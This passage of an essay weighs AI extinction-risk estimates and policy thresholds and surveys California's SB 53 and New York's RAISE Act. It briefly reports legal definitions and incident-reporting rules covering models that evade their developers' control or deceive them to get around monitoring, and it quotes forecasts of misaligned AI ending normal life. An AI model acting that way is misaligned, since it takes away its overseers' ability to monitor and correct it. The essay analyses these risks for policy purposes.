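Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, since they think a government should not limit anyone's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Aryeh Englander replied in the comments on their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that they would increase the risk. He accepted their proposal that policies should do good on balance even if the risk is negligible, and asked that they also do good if the risk is high, but he did not conclude that governments should restrict AI.

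Englander is right about what anyone can infer from ignorance. A burden of proof determines what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't change the facts. A court that acquits for lack of evidence hasn't found the defendant innocent. Tegmark put the burden on the people who denied the threat, so he treated ignorance as a reason to act, while Narayanan and Kapoor treated it as a reason to hold back.

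Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, and they reject the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. If they are right about that, the risk from rogue AI is low, which supports a relaxed attitude much more than the lack of a reference class does.

### Mitchell's premise in late 2026

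Mitchell had argued that superhuman AI was far off because language models learn passively from text and not through a body, but by March 2025 she was less firm about this reason. In a public discussion at Princeton, published as a transcript in Narayanan and Mitchell's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, she called the importance of having a body an intuition and added, "I don't have a proof." Even she had been surprised by how much models could learn from language alone. She allowed that different routes might lead to the same abilities, but still predicted that learning with a body would be far more efficient.

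To illustrate the inefficiency, Mitchell said that ChatGPT's training data reportedly contained 5,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has encountered. But inefficiency makes an ability expensive to develop, and AI companies have been willing to pay for it.

By late 2026 AI systems had solved open problems in research mathematics, a long way from the text prediction that Mitchell doubted in 2023. Just after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving research to work on AI safety. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recounts in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman feared extinction and saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the danger. Green (2026), in *Open letter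 from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained that mathematicians could see the speed of development for themselves, without relying on AI companies' claims. He said they should be "very worried" about it.

Success in mathematics doesn't show that AI will outperform people at everything, and some people still defend Mitchell's premise. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that it is many key innovations away. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to match an AI company's researchers in 2027. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris responded to that forecast by putting the odds at "maybe 20%"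 that within a year misaligned AI will have ended normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war. Not knowing how to build something is weak evidence about when somebody else will, especially while the systems are improving this fast, so it can't justify the near certainty that the word "negligible" requires, though Newport may be right about the missing innovations.

Mitchell now puts more weight on the uncertainty. In March 2026 she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that science fiction had primed people to take extreme scenarios "more seriously than we should perhaps". She added that the polarised predictions in the field showed "how uncertain things are". She didn't think language models yet had the "world models" that people use to deal with new situations, and she was agnostic about whether intelligence requires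 a body. In her most recent interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, August 2026), she discussed why AI doesn't think or reason as people do. That may well be true, but chess programs have beaten every human champion for years without thinking as people do.

Mitchell's "perhaps" is easier to defend than the con side's 2023 verdict. A person can think others overrate a risk and still be unsure how large it is. But if the timing of superhuman AI is as uncertain as she now suggests, she can no longer use it to set an upper limit on the risk that is low enough to call negligible.

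### Gowers and Pinker

Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, writes that he has joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new safety institute because he doesn't know how worried he should be. He calls himself "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position, and wants readers to get past the first objections that occur to them. One such objection was his own main argument in January 2025, that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill people.

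The figures in his introduction are hypothetical. He asks whether he could look his grandson in the face if he believed in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and did little about it. He also calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That works only if the cut is 0.1 percentage points, so even this cautious calculation requires an initial risk of at least 1 in 1,000.

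Pinker is much more confident. The blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September 2026, and he declined because he thought debates were a poor way to find the truth. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed with him about debates but disagreed about most other things. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, had accepted that AI poses real dangers but warned that "doomerism may be counterproductive". His longer reply in November addressed Alexander's estimate that the chance of extinction through AI is between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker dismissed such odds as "moods with decimal points".

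Pinker's verdict still depends on a comparison of probabilities. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) remarks that Alexander's odds make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican presidential nomination in 2028, and links to a betting market. The remark counts against Alexander only if extinction is less likely than Rubio's nomination. Keynes would have allowed Pinker to rank the two without putting a number on either. But the ranking only sets an upper limit somewhere below one in five, and a risk of 5% would satisfy it.

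## What can be decided without an agreed number?

A government weighing one particular measure doesn't need the exact probability of an AI catastrophe. It needs to know whether the probability is high enough for the measure to be worth its cost. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the measure, L the loss if it happens, r the fraction of the risk that the measure removes, and C the cost. On average the measure prevents a loss of p × r × L, which is more than the cost when

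p > C / (rL)

The inputs in the following two examples are invented, and L is 8 billion lives valued at $1 million each, or $8 quadrillion. A research programme that costs $100 billion and removes 1% of the risk is worth its cost if p is above 0.125%. A worldwide halt to AI development that costs $50 trillion and removes half of the risk is worth its cost if p is above 1.25%.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. Both are above the 0.125% threshold for the programme, so the two groups could agree to fund it despite their different estimates. They would disagree about the halt, because its 1.25% threshold lies between their medians. If the risk were as low as that of an asteroid strike, as in LeCun's comparison, it would be 1 in 100 million a year, or less than 1 in a million by 2100, and neither measure would be close to worthwhile.

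People who hold a range instead of a single number can also use the rule, as long as the whole range is on one side of the threshold. Someone who puts the risk between 0.2% and 10% can use it to support the programme, but can't use it to decide about the halt.

### How firm are the thresholds?

The other inputs are guesses too. This table changes one at a time.

| Inputs | Threshold for the programme | Threshold for the halt |
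|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| $10 million per life | 0.0125% | 0.125% |
| Each measure removes a tenth as much risk | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| A quadrillion future lives count as well | about 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 10 million |

If a life is valued at $10 million, both medians are high enough to justify the halt. If the measures work only a tenth as well, both are too low, and the two groups disagree about the programme instead.

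US agencies use about $10 million per life when they write safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same value. Jones, a Stanford economist, derives the share of income s that is worth spending on the risk:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

Jones's cautious inputs are 0.01, 1% and 180, which multiply to about 1.8% of GDP. The 0.01 means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size, the 1% is the risk of extinction, and the 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life in years of consumption. In his equation, Jones rightly puts question marks after the 0.01 and the 1% but not the 180. Economists have long studied what people will pay to avoid ordinary dangers, but nobody has measured how a billion dollars of safety research changes the chance of extinction.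 Most of Jones's simulations favour spending at least 1% of GDP a year. The exceptions combine a low risk with ineffective spending, which is roughly what many sceptics believe.

Even r is hard to define, because p has to be the risk without the measure. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter where Narayanan and Kapoor published their critique, illustrated this with asteroids. If people were certain that they could deflect asteroids, the risk would be about zero, but someone would still need to deflect them. AI's makers also work on controlling it, so it is hard to say what "without the measure" would look like.

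A measure may also increase existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably do this. If they're right, r is negative and the restrictions can't be justified at any value of p. For example, a halt that only careful companies obeyed might increase the risk by letting careless ones take the lead. But as Englander noted, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be sure that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

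The cost C has to include the harm done by diverting attention from present harms, which was Mitchell's complaint, so someone has to estimate how large it is. If it were $20 billion, the programme's threshold would rise from 0.125% to 0.15%. It would have to exceed $200 billion before the superforecasters' median fell below the threshold.

The biggest drawback of a halt may be that people would go without the benefits of AI. The legal scholar John McGinnis rejects current regulation for existential risk on this ground, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Economic models don't settle how much those benefits are worth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for humanity might decline to build AI that can do all human work if the extinction risk can't be brought to zero. They assume that extra wealth improves people's lives only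 up to a limit, and without that limit the expected gains can outweigh the risk of extinction. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer.

### Pascal's wager

If L is large enough, any probability above zero is enough to justify acting. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize people who count everyone who might ever live, including simulated people, and so conclude that existential risk should always come first. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence, because the stakes are infinite. The last row of the table counts a quadrillion future lives, and with that many, LeCun's asteroid odds, added up to 2100, would justify even the halt.

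That is a good reason not to let a guess about the distant future decide policy. But the two worked cases count only people alive today, and 0.38% is not a vanishingly small probability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications, but they argue that nobody has good grounds for the 1%. Another commenter on their essay, who put the risk from AI at perhaps 1 in 10,000, pointed out that nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power plant to have that chance of breaking.

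There has been a similar argument about particle accelerators. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on the fear that an accelerator might destroy the Earth, multiplied $5 million per life by the world's population and got a result very unfavourable to the accelerators. The legal scholar Richard Posner had avoided such results by valuing lives less when the danger to them was remote. The article rightly rejects this, since an unlikely threat to a person's life doesn't make that life worth less. Physicists had a better answer, which was to lower the estimated probability of disaster. Cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, but nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

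### The same figure, read differently

Lina Khan's optimistic 15% is twelve times the threshold for the halt. She may have been thinking of the 85% chance that things go well. Narayanan and Kapoor would have called about 0.015% optimistic, which is too low even for the research programme. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe how experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. So even if everyone agreed on 15%, they might not agree on what to do.

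Two people can also give the same figure on very different grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a paper by Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that equal estimates can deserve different confidence and so call for different decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI extinction do badly on two of the paper's three tests of confidence: good evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion.

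The threshold rule ignores this difference, which matters whenever a government can find out more before it acts. Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 5% from solid evidence, and another says 5% because the risk is equally likely to be 10% or one in a million. Under the invented inputs, both estimates favour the halt. But research that established which of the second adviser's two values was right would have a 50% chance of preventing a needless $50 trillion halt. It would therefore be worth up to $25 trillion in the second adviser's case and nothing in the first's. When the evidence is weak, a government has a strong reason to pay for better evidence, provided the danger doesn't arrive first.

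### Must the public be able to check the reasons?

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to governments acting on forecasts they can't explain. Someone who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because people are free to ignore them. But people can't opt out of a law, so a government that bases one on a forecast owes them an explanation, which a forecaster with only a hunch can't provide. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The restrictions would mainly hurt the people and companies that benefit from such models, and the government would be asking them to make that sacrifice for a danger it couldn't demonstrate.

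This is a strong argument against a minister who bans something and cites "10%", but it doesn't show that a government needs a probability. Britain introduced conscription in the spring of 1939, two years after Keynes wrote that nobody could calculate the chance of a European war. Germany had occupied Prague that March, and anyone could judge what that meant. The government owed the public evidence that people could examine for themselves. For AI, serious enough test results and incidents could provide that evidence. The argument also leaves out the companies. A company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to its mistakes, and it can't prove to them that the risk is small either.

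*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein favours precaution when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can work out its probability. He thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" then, and that regulators can act on less evidence than usual, though he still wants them to choose the cheapest means of reaching the goal. His advice is harder to apply to AI than to a bridge. A thicker beam makes a bridge safer, but people disagree about whether restrictions on AI would lower the risk or raise it.

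### Policies for a range of risks

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Such policies satisfy the threshold rule even when p is zero, because their benefits unrelated to extinction outweigh their harms.

Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* brought Narayanan together with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who gave a 20% chance that AI would kill everyone and a 70% chance of some catastrophe. They disagreed widely about when artificial general intelligence, which they defined as AI able to do every economically valuable task, would arrive. Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Narayanan put the chance for 2029 or 2030 at 1% at most, and found one in a million more believable.

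Narayanan suspected that he and Kokotajlo would find it easier to agree on policy than on the facts. Kokotajlo thought this was a bold claim, but he then proposed laws requiring companies to keep the public and the government informed about their progress, and Narayanan strongly supported them. Kokotajlo wanted people to see what was coming in time to react, while Narayanan thought transparency would help with the dangers that worried him.

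A policy can be worthwhile at every level of risk and still be far too weak if the risk is high. If the risk is 10%, a measure that removes 1% of it leaves 9.9%. This is why Englander asked that policies also do good if the risk is high, though "do good" may be too modest a standard. Another commenter on the essay argued that preparing for one possible future often makes another worse, so anyone who sets priorities is judging likelihood, however uncertain they say they are. Transparency largely avoids that conflict, but a halt does not, because it is either a huge waste or well worth it, depending on p and r.

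### What regulators do

Regulators in some industries set numerical limits on risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident that damages a reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Aviation authorities require that a failure that would destroy an airliner occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers measure how often parts fail and combine the rates in a model. Experience can then show whether such models underestimate the risk. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is more than twice the American benchmark, although it applies only to American reactors.

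California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk without specifying a probability. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

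New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses California's definition of harm. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the amendment that made this change, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it. An earlier version of the Act came closer to a test of likelihood. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

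Both laws contain other numbers, all of which can be counted or measured. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They refer to likelihood only through the words "foreseeable" and "material", without specifying how likely a harm has to be to count as material.

The laws may also produce some of the missing data. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California is to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. A count of such cases would be more direct evidence about loss of control than deepfake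 fraud is, though it wouldn't give the probability of extinction.

Large developers must also set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Neither law sets a level of risk above which a company must not release a model.
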